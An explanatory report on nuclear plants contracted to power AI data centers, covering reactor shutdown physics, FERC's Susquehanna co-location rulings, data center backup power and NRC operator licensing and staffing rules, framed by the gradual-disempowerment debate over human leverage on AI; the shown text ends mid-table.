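# Licensed Operators, NRC Shutdown Orders and the Nuclear Plants That Supply Data Centers

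## Nuclear plants, data centers and how a reactor is stopped

The United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors, which generate nearly 20% of its electricity, according to Google's announcement *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been signing contracts of up to 20 years for some of that electricity to supply data centers, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI systems and need power day and night. Federal law requires the people who work a reactor's controls to be individually licensed. It also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, order a reactor to shut down. Operators and the NRC could therefore, in principle, turn off part of the electricity supply that AI depends on, and the question is how much control that gives them over a data center.

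Stopping a reactor, cutting power to a data center and stopping a computation are three separate events. When a reactor stops, the data center it supplies often stays on because the public grid draws on hundreds of other power plants. If the data center loses its outside supply, its computers may keep running on batteries and backup generators, and the owner may be able to move the work to another site.

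### How a plant sells power to a data center

Most of the deals are power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's output. They do not require a direct wire between the plant and the data center. The plant feeds electricity into the public grid, the data center draws electricity from it elsewhere, and the contract sets the payments. Engineers and regulators call this supply "front of the meter".

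"Behind the meter" means that the plant supplies the data center directly, before the power reaches the public transmission grid. The meter is the point where the grid operator measures what the plant delivers. When the reactor stops, the effect on a behind-the-meter customer depends heavily on the wiring. A front-of-the-meter customer may notice only a later change in its bill.

### Which plants supply which companies

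The largest contract covers Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that Talen Energy mostly owns and runs. POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes a 17-year agreement for up to 1,920 of the plant's 2,476 megawatts (MW). Talen began by supplying 300 MW behind the meter and planned to move Amazon to front-of-the-meter supply in spring 2026. In November 2026, Talen still counted the contract toward its income through 2036, according to Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026).

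Constellation, which operates the largest US reactor fleet, signed 20-year agreements with both Amazon and Google within about a week in the autumn of 2026, as Walton reported in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (2026). PJM runs the grid across 13 states, from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. Both agreements pay for uprates, in which turbines, steam generators or control systems are replaced so that an existing reactor produces more electricity. Amazon's agreement covers the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026) reports that the income should help Constellation relicense the plant for another 20 years. Google also has an agreement with Georgia Power for uprates at four reactors.

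The remaining deals would bring back closed plants. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after starting decommissioning, the process that takes a plant permanently out of service, according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Owners are now trying to restart three such plants, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. Two have contracts with technology companies, and Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft and Google as the backers. Microsoft's plant is the Crane Clean Energy Center, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1. Constellation expects to restart it in 2027 but still needs the NRC's permission, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Google's plant is Duane Arnold in Iowa.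 In September, the Department of Energy closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for its restart, according to Proctor's *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

| Plant | Buyer | Megawatts | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | up to 1,920 by 2032 | Operating; deliveries due to rise in stages | POWER Magazine |
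| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Amazon | 690 | Operating; 190 MW uprate due 2030 to 2032 | World Nuclear News |
| 11 Constellation reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey | Google | 890, all of it new output | Operating; uprates due by the end of 2032 | Corio |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 835 | Closed in 2019; restart planned for 2027 | World Nuclear News |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | over 600 | Closed in 2020; restart in preparation | Corio |

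The third restart, Palisades in Michigan, is the furthest along and the only one not backed by a technology company. The Associated Press reported that its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026, then paused after a fuel assembly tilted.

If every project in the table succeeds, the contracts will cover about 4,900 MW by the end of 2032, roughly the output of five large reactors. Apart from Susquehanna's original 300 MW, the power goes to the public grid, or will once the closed plants restart.

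### How a reactor makes power

A nuclear plant generates electricity by boiling water. In the fuel, a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons. In steady operation, on average exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, so the chain reaction continues at a constant rate. The heat makes steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. About a third of the heat becomes electricity, so a reactor that delivers 1,000 MW to the grid produces about 3,000 MW of heat. The plant releases the other 2,000 MW into a river, a lake, the sea or the air.

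Operators control the reaction partly with control rods, which contain boron or another material that absorbs neutrons. With the rods fully inserted, too few neutrons are left to keep the reaction going.

### What happens in a scram

A scram, or trip, is the rapid insertion of the control rods. Automatic systems start one when pressure, temperature, neutron levels or some other reading goes outside its limits. An operator can also start one using switches in the control room.

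In a pressurized water reactor, the most common US type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A scram cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in under their own weight in two or three seconds, so a loss of electricity to the magnets also stops the reactor. In a boiling water reactor, such as those at Susquehanna, the rods enter from below, and stored high-pressure water drives them up in about the same time.

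The chain reaction collapses within seconds, and power from fission drops to around a tenth of its former level or less. Some products of earlier fissions go on emitting neutrons for a minute or so, which causes some further fission, but very little remains after ten minutes.

The plant stops supplying electricity just as fast. Valves shut off the steam to the turbine and a breaker disconnects the generator from the grid, usually within a minute of the scram. Other power plants then have to replace the full 1,000 MW. Operators confirm that all the rods went in, that water is still reaching the reactor or its steam generators, and that the plant's own equipment has power. Steam that would have driven the turbine goes around it to a condenser, or out through relief valves.

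What the scram doesn't stop is decay heat. Splitting uranium leaves behind radioactive fragments, and these give off heat as they decay, whatever the position of the rods. A common textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, estimates how much:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the heat the reactor produced at full power, t is the time since the scram, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. For a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power and had run at that level for one year, T is about 31.6 million. One hour after the scram, t is 3,600. The first term in the brackets is then 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference, 0.163, multiplied by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or 1.07% of full power.

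| Time since scram | Share of full heat | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | about 190 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | about 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | about 14 MW |

The formula can be off by 20% or 30%, but it shows that the heat falls steeply at first and then very slowly. The 32 MW left after an hour is still enough to boil away about 50 tonnes of water every hour, and if nobody replaces that water, the fuel eventually overheats and melts. This happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island unit 2, next door to the Crane reactor. Unit 2 scrammed within seconds of the first fault, as designed, but about half its core melted over the following hours because it lost its cooling water.

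### Why a stopped plant needs the grid

The pumps that remove the decay heat run on electricity, as do the plant's instruments, ventilation, battery chargers and the cooling for the pool that holds used fuel. Once the generator has stopped, the plant has to buy this electricity from the grid. It needs from a few megawatts to a few tens of megawatts, depending on which pumps are on. If the grid connection fails, emergency diesel generators start automatically within seconds, and batteries keep the most important instruments working in the meantime.

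This limits what anyone can safely do with the grid connection. Disconnecting a plant completely takes away its normal power supply for cooling and leaves it dependent on its diesel generators, so the connection isn't a safe way to switch off a plant from outside, without its operators. A planned, safe shutdown keeps the grid line in service and stops only the outward flow of power.

### How long a restart takes

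A plant usually returns to the grid one to three days after a trip that breaks nothing important. The staff must find out why it tripped and fix the cause before restarting. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly, can also delay the restart. It builds up for roughly the first eight to ten hours after a scram, then decays over two or three days. Operators can usually overcome its effect by withdrawing the rods further when the fuel is fresh, but near the end of a fuel cycle they may have to wait for it to decay. They then restart the chain reaction, warm up the turbine, connect the generator and raise power in steps. Getting back to full output can take another day or so.

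The licensee, the company that holds the plant's NRC license, normally needs no new NRC permission for this kind of restart. A scram by one operator usually stops at least a day of output, or about 24,000 megawatt-hours per day for a 1,000 MW reactor. The plant stays off for long only if something else prevents a restart, such as damage, an NRC order, or a shortage of licensed operators willing to start it again.

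### Why the question matters for AI risk

Interest in this comes from an argument that people might gradually lose control of their own societies without any AI system seizing power. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. The systems also need people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can ignore what those people want for very long. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

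AI could remove the need for human labor. If machines do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on using people will lose out to competitors that don't. People would then lose both their wages and the leverage they had from being needed. According to this argument, AI would also pursue whatever the system already rewards, including things that are bad for people, and would do so more effectively. Trouble in one area would spread to others, for instance when companies use economic power to shape regulation. Eventually people would no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, even though nobody had decided that this should happen.

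The argument about the power to refuse orders bears most directly on reactors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state's security forces consist of people "capable of questioning or refusing orders", and that even totalitarian governments need human agents. They support this partly with the example of "rentier states", which live on oil income or similar revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This is reasonable evidence that governments pay more attention to people they depend on, but much weaker evidence about a few dozen technicians at one site, whose employer can discipline them and whose work the law closely prescribes.

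The wider argument has critics too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A loss of electricity is one way that progress could be interrupted, so it is worth knowing who can cut the supply.

A reactor is a useful test case because a company can't lawfully run one of today's large reactors without licensed people at the controls, however good the software gets. Lawmakers and regulators wrote that requirement for safety, so any leverage it gives people over AI is a side effect. The argument is about this kind of side effect, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the alignment of states with human interests as "a byproduct of their dependence on human participation and support". If people keep influence over AI wherever it depends on their work, some of that influence should be visible in a nuclear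 control room. If it is slight even there, because the grid replaces the lost power or the company finds someone else to do the work, that would be a reason to doubt how much protection less formal kinds of dependence offer.

This is only one case, though. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with millions of people becoming unnecessary across a whole economy. The staff of a single plant could have little power over a data center even if workers as a group had a lot.

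Companies that run reactors are also using AI. Corio writes that under the October 2026 agreement, Constellation is deploying Google's Gemini Enterprise agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to plan uprates, streamline construction and optimize plant output. Working the reactor's controls is still a job for licensed operators.

### Who can do what

- Licensed operators, whom the NRC licenses individually to work the controls, can scram the reactor within seconds.
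- Senior operators, who hold a license to direct the licensed operators as well as to work the controls, can order a shutdown.
- The licensee decides when to run the plant, within the limits in its license, and employs the people who run it.
- The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, or refuse to let a closed one start, but has no switch of its own.
- Armed guards control who enters the plant, though they have no authority to work the reactor.
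- Refueling crews replace part of the fuel every 18 to 24 months at most plants, and without them output eventually runs down.
- Grid operators and local utilities control the lines, and can bring in power from elsewhere when a reactor stops.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, can block or allow changes to how a plant connects to a data center.
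- The Department of Energy lends money for restarts and uprates, and in an emergency can order power plants to keep generating.
- The data center's owner can stop a computation without touching the power supply, or keep it going on backup power after the supply fails.

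## What Amazon's data centers lose when Susquehanna stops

In March 2024, Talen announced the sale of a data center campus beside the Susquehanna plant to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*, Amazon planned a 960 MW data center on the campus, which was connected directly to the plant. Of the technology companies' nuclear deals, this is the one where stopping a reactor would have come closest to shutting down a data center.

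The plant's interconnection service agreement limited how much power the campus could take. This contract among Talen, PJM and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, governs the plant's connection to the grid. In 2023 the three amended it so that Talen could supply up to 150 MW from each reactor, 300 MW in all, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). In return, Talen had to install equipment that kept grid power from reaching the data center and disconnected the data center if the plant stopped generating. The campus had no right to grid power when the reactors were off.

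PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that checks PJM's markets for abuses, told FERC that the main benefit of the arrangement to the data center campus was avoiding regulation and the charges for using the grid. Talen argued that a customer has a right to the fastest and cheapest supply it can find.

### What happened when one reactor stopped

One of Susquehanna's units went out of service unexpectedly in November 2023, a few months before the sale. The campus should have switched to the other unit but instead drew power from the public grid for several hours, as Talen later acknowledged to FERC. The data center apparently lost no power.

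The plant, the campus and the grid were all electrically connected, and current flows from whichever generators are running. When a reactor trips and the breakers stay closed, power can flow from the grid through the idle plant's equipment to the campus. PPL objected that a large customer its staff normally couldn't see might start drawing power from the grid without warning, just after the grid had lost a reactor.

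Talen paid PPL for the power and changed the equipment. If the plant loses its output, redundant signals now open an isolation breaker that cuts the campus off from the grid. Exelon and American Electric Power, utilities that opposed the arrangement, doubted that this would work. Constellation, which wanted to make similar deals, replied that such relays are a straightforward way to disconnect the campus, and that PJM and PPL had reviewed the design.

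A scram therefore blacks out the campus only if one breaker works and cuts off its outside supply. If the breaker fails, the grid supplies the campus and the servers keep running. Talen added the breaker to stop the campus from taking grid power it had no right to, and any influence this gave the reactor's operators over Amazon was accidental.

### Why the other reactor couldn't simply take over

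In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve a new version of the agreement that raised the direct supply from 300 to 480 MW and set out what would happen if a reactor tripped. If the reactor serving the campus stopped, the campus would separate. Talen could then supply it from the other reactor, but only after coordinating with PPL and getting PJM's authorization. In some cases, Talen would first have to buy replacement capacity from another generator. PJM also barred Talen from installing equipment to switch reactors automatically.

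PJM pays power plants for capacity, a commitment to be available when the grid needs them, and Susquehanna's second reactor had such a commitment. Suppose each reactor produces 1,238 MW, and the first sends 480 MW of this to Amazon's campus and then trips. The grid loses the other 758 MW. If the second reactor diverted 480 MW to the campus, the grid would be short by the full 1,238 MW, and other customers would in effect be backing up the data center. PJM could refuse the switch when supplies were tight, and the campus would have to wait for the first reactor to return.

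With both reactors down, there was nothing on site to switch to. The campus would have to run on its own backup power.

FERC rejected the new agreement, so these rules never took effect and the older 300 MW version stayed in force. That version already required the campus to separate, but Exelon and AEP pointed out that it contained nothing about backup from the second reactor.

### Why FERC rejected the larger connection

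Much of the argument before FERC was about money. Exelon and AEP said the campus would use the grid without paying for it, which they estimated would cost other customers up to $140 million a year. They argued that a reactor can't run without a grid connection, so a customer that depends on the reactor also depends on the grid. A data center's demand goes up and down, while reactors normally run at a steady output, so other power plants have to make up the difference.

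Talen answered that $140 million was just what PPL would charge a 480 MW customer at its ordinary retail rate. PPL had built nothing to serve the campus, so it had no costs to shift onto anyone. This answers the figure well but doesn't resolve the underlying complaint. PJM told a Maryland hearing in September 2024 that a data center wired to a power plant is synchronized with the grid and benefits from it "under any configuration".

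On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the agreement by two votes to one, with two commissioners not taking part. The majority ruled only on whether PJM had justified departing from FERC's standard connection agreement, not on who was right about the costs or whether direct supply was a good idea. A grid operator that wants different terms has to show that they are necessary because of a specific reliability concern, a novel legal issue or some other unique factor. PJM had taken many of the new terms from its general guidance on such projects, and other companies wanted similar deals, which in the majority's view made it hard to argue that Susquehanna was a special case.

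The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented. He would have accepted the agreement and required regular reports on how it worked. He wrote that by rejecting it, FERC was discarding protections that PPL itself wanted and creating a national security risk, because American leadership in AI depends on data centers, which need reliable power. Commissioner Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, replied that the reliability and security claims were unproven. He also warned that approval would set a precedent for every similar project.

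Phillips's first point was stronger, because the rejection left the 300 MW arrangement running under the older, vaguer rules. The security argument looks weaker in hindsight, since within eight months Amazon found another way to buy much more of the same plant's output.

FERC confirmed its decision in April 2025. It also clarified that other companies could still propose non-standard agreements for data centers beside power plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). Talen's subsidiary took the case to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (FERC, 2025).

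### Amazon's move to the grid

Talen signed the contract for up to 1,920 MW in June 2025 without waiting for the court. The contract runs through 2042. Deliveries rise to 840–1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,680–1,920 MW in 2032, according to Utility Dive. Talen sells the electricity to Amazon as a retail supplier and PPL delivers it over the public grid, so the deal didn't need FERC's approval. Amazon pays the normal transmission and distribution charges and can use the power at any of its Pennsylvania sites.

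If a Susquehanna unit is out, Talen's other power plants can cover the supply to Amazon, chief executive Mac McFarland told investors on a call, as POWER Magazine reported. Those plants can't replace the carbon-free part of the contract, which has to come from the reactors. McFarland called this a smaller component than the energy and capacity. Talen has more plants to draw on than it did when it signed the contract. By mid-2026 it owned about 15.7 gigawatts of generation, of which 2.2 were nuclear, according to Talen Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

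If Susquehanna stops, Amazon still has power and Talen bears the cost of replacing the reactors' output, which a rough calculation can estimate. Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year from the contract at full volume. If Amazon takes 1,920 MW every hour, that is about 16.8 million megawatt-hours a year, or $83 each. One day's supply is 46,080 megawatt-hours. In the second quarter of 2026, daytime wholesale power averaged about $37 per megawatt-hour in PPL's area and $66 at PJM's main western trading point. At those prices, Talen could replace a day's supply for between $1.7 million and $3 million, less than the $3.8 million Amazon would pay for it. Talen would also lose whatever the reactors normally earn, and prices in a heat wave or cold snap can be many times higher.

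It is less clear whether the original campus moved to the grid in spring 2026 as planned. The move depended on transmission work scheduled for the plant's refueling outage, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Talen Energy told investors that the unit 1 outage, the planned window for the move, ran from March 23 to May 4, 2026, but the end of the outage doesn't prove that the campus switched over. If the work was delayed, up to 300 MW of data centers could still be behind the isolation breaker.

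### FERC's new rules for data centers beside power plants

Other companies still wanted direct connections, and Talen said it would keep pressing for them too. In February 2025, FERC opened a broader case on whether PJM's rules for these projects were adequate. FERC (2025) used PJM's term "co-located load" and defined it as a customer physically connected to a power plant's facilities on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the transmission system.

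PJM argued in March 2025 that its existing rules were good enough, though it offered several possible changes. Some would use relays to block or limit backup power from the grid. Another would have the data center accept interruptions because nobody had secured enough generating capacity to guarantee its supply. Trade groups for power producers wanted firm rules quickly. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, complained that the current rules were rigid and ambiguous.

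On December 18, 2025, FERC ordered PJM to rewrite its rules and create three transmission services for co-located customers. The first is a firm service, under which the customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts from the grid. The second is non-firm, so the grid operator can withdraw it when transmission capacity is short. The third is a temporary non-firm service for customers waiting for grid upgrades. PJM was to propose the detailed terms in 2026, subject to FERC's approval.

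This lets the owner of a data center beside a reactor choose how much grid backup to buy. A 300 MW campus might reserve 100 MW of firm service, enough for its cooling and its most important computers. If the reactor tripped, the campus would have to shed the other 200 MW or run it on its own generators.

### Backup power inside a data center

Large data centers usually have two layers of backup power. The first is the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, a set of batteries and electronics between the incoming power and the computers. It takes over within milliseconds and carries the load until the second layer, a set of diesel generators, starts and picks it up. The generators usually take less than a minute to do this, and the batteries typically last five to ten minutes.

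The batteries often don't power the largest cooling machines. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so tightly packed AI servers can overheat within minutes if the generators fail to start, even while the batteries still have charge.

Once the generators start, the fuel supply limits how long they can run. A campus drawing 300 MW would need at least 100 generators of 3 MW each, plus spares. Diesel generators of this size burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the campus would use about 21,000 gallons an hour, or two to three tanker trucks' worth. Data centers commonly store enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours, which would be about half a million to a million gallons here. After that, the computers would need continued fuel deliveries to keep running. Air pollution permits may also limit how long the generators can run.

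Some AI computing needs less protection. Training a large model can take weeks, but the software regularly saves a copy of the model's current state, called a checkpoint. After a power failure, the developers restart from the last checkpoint and lose perhaps minutes or hours of work. Some owners therefore provide less backup power for training hardware. Services that answer users' requests can't pause this way, but their owners can often send the requests to another site.

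### Losing both reactors under three arrangements

Suppose both reactors are producing their full 2,476 MW, and the campus, which has full backup, is drawing 300 MW. Both reactors then trip within seconds of each other, while the grid's lines remain undamaged. A double trip is unlikely because each reactor has its own protection system, but a shared cause such as an earthquake could trip both.

| Arrangement | Plant output the grid loses | Campus demand added to the grid | Total the grid must replace |
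|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated direct supply | 2,176 MW | none | 2,176 MW |
| Direct supply with grid backup | 2,176 MW | 300 MW | 2,476 MW |
| Front of the meter | 2,476 MW | none, as the grid already supplies it | 2,476 MW |

With an isolated direct supply, the breaker opens and the campus loses all its outside power in a fraction of a second. The data center's staff get alarms immediately. The batteries take over, the generators start, and users may notice nothing.

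The reactors may take longer to restart than the generators' stored fuel lasts. Amazon would then have to keep trucking in fuel, move work elsewhere or start shutting computers down. It could also ask PJM and PPL for temporary grid power. The events of November 2023 showed that the grid could supply the campus, so the main obstacles would be permission and spare capacity. If PJM and PPL both refused for long enough, computing at the site would stop, whereas a campus with no generators would stop within minutes.

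Grid backup removes most of this problem. The breaker stays closed, and the campus keeps drawing its 300 MW, now from other power plants. Its batteries may take over briefly if the voltage dips. The shutdown affects PJM's dispatchers much more than Amazon, because they have lost 2,176 MW of supply and gained a 300 MW customer. If the campus has bought only non-firm service, they can order it to stop drawing from the grid, and it then has to return to diesel.

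In front of the meter, the campus has its own supply from the grid, so nothing needs to switch when Susquehanna stops. PJM's dispatchers see the loss within seconds, and the frequency of the whole eastern US grid falls slightly, probably by about a tenth of a hertz from its normal 60. Other generators raise their output automatically while the dispatchers call up reserves, and Talen's traders have to find replacement power. Amazon's staff could well not notice the shutdown until it is reported in the news. The data centers keep running, and would do so even if Amazon were taking the full 1,920 MW at sites across Pennsylvania, unless the grid was already close to a shortage.

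The result could be different if a fault on the grid tripped the reactors. Damage to the lines or the switching station beside the plant could cut off a campus with grid backup, and perhaps a front-of-the-meter campus that shared the same equipment. The same damage would then have caused both the reactor trip and the blackout, so restarting the reactors wouldn't necessarily restore the campus's power.

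Data centers can also leave the grid without anyone ordering them to. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 MW of data centers switched themselves to backup power, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. The grid suddenly had too much electricity, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. A reactor trip that disturbed the local voltage badly enough might also make data centers switch to backup power, which would keep the computers running.

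### Who can cut off a data center on the grid

Once Amazon's supply comes through the grid, the control room staff at PPL, the utility, are best placed to cut it. They can open the breakers that feed a large customer, often remotely and within seconds. They can lawfully do this only for limited reasons, mainly unpaid bills, danger to people or equipment, and grid emergencies. If PPL disconnected Amazon for any other reason, Amazon's lawyers and Pennsylvania's utility regulator, which oversees how PPL treats its customers, would quickly get involved.

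Talen supplies Amazon's electricity but doesn't control the power lines. If Talen stopped supplying electricity under the contract, Pennsylvania's rules would normally make PPL the default supplier, at a price that follows the wholesale market. Amazon's bill would change, and it would have a contract dispute with Talen.

PJM's dispatchers have more authority in a shortage. They first use reserves, import electricity from neighboring grids and call on customers who have agreed to use less electricity in exchange for payment. The Department of Energy may also order power plants to keep running. If these steps aren't enough, PJM tells the utilities how many megawatts to disconnect, and each utility chooses which customers lose power. Utilities usually rotate these cuts among neighborhood circuits. A large data center often has its own high-voltage connection, so it might keep its power while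 nearby houses lose theirs, unless the utility has included it in its plans. A 2025 Texas law addresses this on the state's own grid by requiring new customers of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

If grid frequency falls far enough, relays automatically disconnect customers before anyone has time to decide. Losing both Susquehanna reactors on an ordinary day shouldn't bring the grid near that point.

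Even if PPL opened the breaker, Amazon's batteries and generators would start as they would after a reactor trip on an isolated supply. To stop the computers at once, someone at Amazon would have to shut them down.

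## The licensed operators in the control room

Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 law behind most US nuclear regulation, requires the NRC to license the individuals who operate reactors, set their qualifications and suspend their licenses if they break the rules. NRC regulations, not the Act, set how many operators a plant needs and require someone to be in the control room, so the NRC can loosen those requirements without a vote in Congress.

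Part 55 of the NRC's regulations covers licensed operators. Section 50.54 lists conditions of every plant's license, and paragraphs (i) to (m) deal with the control room.

### Who may touch the controls

The eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (Part 55) defines controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. The switches that move the control rods are one example. Only a licensed operator or senior operator may work the controls, except that trainees may do so with a licensed person beside them giving directions. Refueling crews may load and unload fuel if a senior operator is there to direct them.

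Other equipment can change a reactor's power indirectly. Boiling water reactors such as Susquehanna's preheat the water returning to the core. If a technician shuts off one of the heaters, colder water reaches the fuel and the power rises. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, nobody may operate such equipment without the knowledge and consent of a licensed person at the controls. So PJM's dispatchers can ask Talen to lower Susquehanna's output, but they can't make the change remotely without the operator's agreement.

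While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls, within a defined area near the panels. When the reactor is stopped, a licensed person must still be at the controls for as long as the reactor contains fuel, and a senior operator must be on site.

### How many people each shift needs

Paragraph (m) also sets the minimum number of licensed people on site for each shift. The number depends on how many reactors the plant has, how many are running, and whether they share a control room, as Susquehanna's two reactors do.

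| Reactors running | Crane, one reactor | Susquehanna, two reactors and one control room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior operator, 1 licensed operator | 1 senior operator, 2 licensed operators |
| One | 2 senior operators, 2 licensed operators | 2 senior operators, 3 licensed operators |
| Two | n/a | 2 senior operators, 3 licensed operators |

A reactor that has stopped but is still hot counts as "running" here. With two control rooms, Susquehanna would need three senior operators and four licensed operators to run both reactors.

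Five people can lawfully operate nearly 2,500 MW of generating capacity. Actual shifts are larger because they also include unlicensed operators who work pumps and valves around the plant, an engineer who advises the crew, and enough people for the fire brigade and the emergency plan.

A company can ask the NRC for an exemption from these numbers. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* explains how its staff should judge the request. Companies with newer designs have had the most reason to ask for one, because the table was designed for large reactors of the existing type.

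### Why the rule followed Three Mile Island

Before the 1979 accident, the NRC required a licensed person at the controls of a running reactor, but the senior operator could be elsewhere on the site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026).

Two operators were at the panels of Three Mile Island unit 2 when the accident began at about four in the morning. The shift supervisor was in an office beside the control room, and the foreman was in the turbine building dealing with a blocked water-treatment unit, according to the presidential commission on the accident. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining the reactor's cooling water, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

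More people wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since the supervisor and foreman soon joined the operators and the crew still misunderstood what was happening. Investigators also blamed poor training, confusing instruments and a failure to pass on lessons from a similar incident at another plant. The NRC changed its requirements in all these areas.

The NRC wanted a senior operator in the control room at all times without confining the person in charge of the shift there. According to an NRC paper prepared for the rule, this came from the agency's post-accident action plan, which called for at least one more senior operator. The NRC published the rule on July 11, 1983, and it took effect on January 1, 1984. It had little immediate effect on most plants, according to a later NRC summary, because the agency had already put most of the rule's requirements into their technical specifications,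 the binding limits in each plant's license.

### How someone becomes an operator

Most reactor operators first spend several years at a plant, often operating equipment outside the control room. They then take a licensing course that usually lasts 18 months to two years and combines classroom study, simulator practice and supervised shifts. Engineers and experienced staff can sometimes train directly for a senior license.

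Applicants have to make at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the real reactor or on a simulator that copies its control room. For new reactors, NRC inspectors check the simulator before changes made on it can count, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. A physician examines each applicant and re-examines licensed operators every two years.

The exam has a written part and an operating test, in which applicants handle simulated faults and show that they can carry out tasks around the plant. Companies may write the exam themselves, subject to NRC approval. Someone who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

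An operator can't take the license to another employer because it covers only the plant and controls named in it. The holder also can't transfer it to anyone else, according to eCFR's *Licenses*. Constellation, for example, couldn't staff Crane's control room with a crew from Calvert Cliffs. Those operators would first have to learn Crane's equipment and get new licenses, although the NRC can waive parts of the exam for people with recent experience at a comparable plant.

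This makes a crew hard to replace, but the company has a good deal of power over who gets and keeps a license. The company must request an applicant's exam and certify that it needs another operator. A license normally lasts six years, but it ends early if the holder leaves or is fired, or if the company decides the person no longer needs it.

Companies also have some licensed people outside the regular crews, such as managers, instructors and engineers. To keep a license active, a person must work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. People who work fewer shifts can return to duty after 40 hours on shift under the direction of an active license holder, provided their training and medical checks are up to date. A company that expects a labor dispute can have them complete the 40 hours before it starts.

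### What happens when a shift falls short

A reactor keeps running when someone leaves the control room. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven lapses in control room staffing between 1992 and 1994, several of them with a reactor at full power. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, all the licensed operators left the area at the controls for five to ten seconds, until an engineer noticed. At Byron in Illinois, the only senior operator in a control room serving two reactors left for about 22 minutes to look at an equipment problem. One of the reactors was at full power, and the remaining operators didn't realize the senior operator was gone until someone phoned.

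These were mistakes, and the notice mentions no shutdown resulting from any of them. Several plants traced them to causes such as human error, poor communication and a false belief that enough staff were present. In some cases, the NRC took enforcement action against companies and individual operators. Even a few seconds' absence can break the rule on presence.

Standard technical specifications let the total number of people on a shift fall below the minimum for up to two hours if a member is unexpectedly absent, such as through sudden illness, and the company acts immediately to find a replacement. During those two hours, the plant still needs a senior operator in the control room and someone at the controls. Older versions of the specifications explicitly don't extend this grace period to a position left empty at shift change because the next person is late, so the outgoing operator has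 to stay.

If nobody arrives, managers call in off-duty operators. The standard specifications don't set a shutdown timetable for a staff shortage, but running the reactor below minimum staffing for more than two hours would violate the license. A manager who couldn't find anyone would be expected to shut the reactor down with the operators still present.

### How far a small crew can stretch

The NRC limits working hours because tired operators make mistakes. Operators may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must usually have at least ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in every nine days. Over longer periods, a company can comply by keeping each operator's average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

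These limits make it possible to estimate how many willing people a company needs to keep a reactor running. Two 12-hour shifts a day make 14 shifts a week. Crane must have two senior operators on each shift, so it has 28 senior shifts to fill. One person can work six 12-hour shifts within the 72-hour limit, so the plant needs five senior operators (28 divided by six is 4.7). It needs another five people for the two licensed operator positions, which brings the total to ten.

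| How long the plant has to run | Crane | Susquehanna, both reactors |
|---|---|---|
| One week at the normal maximum | 10 people | 12 people |
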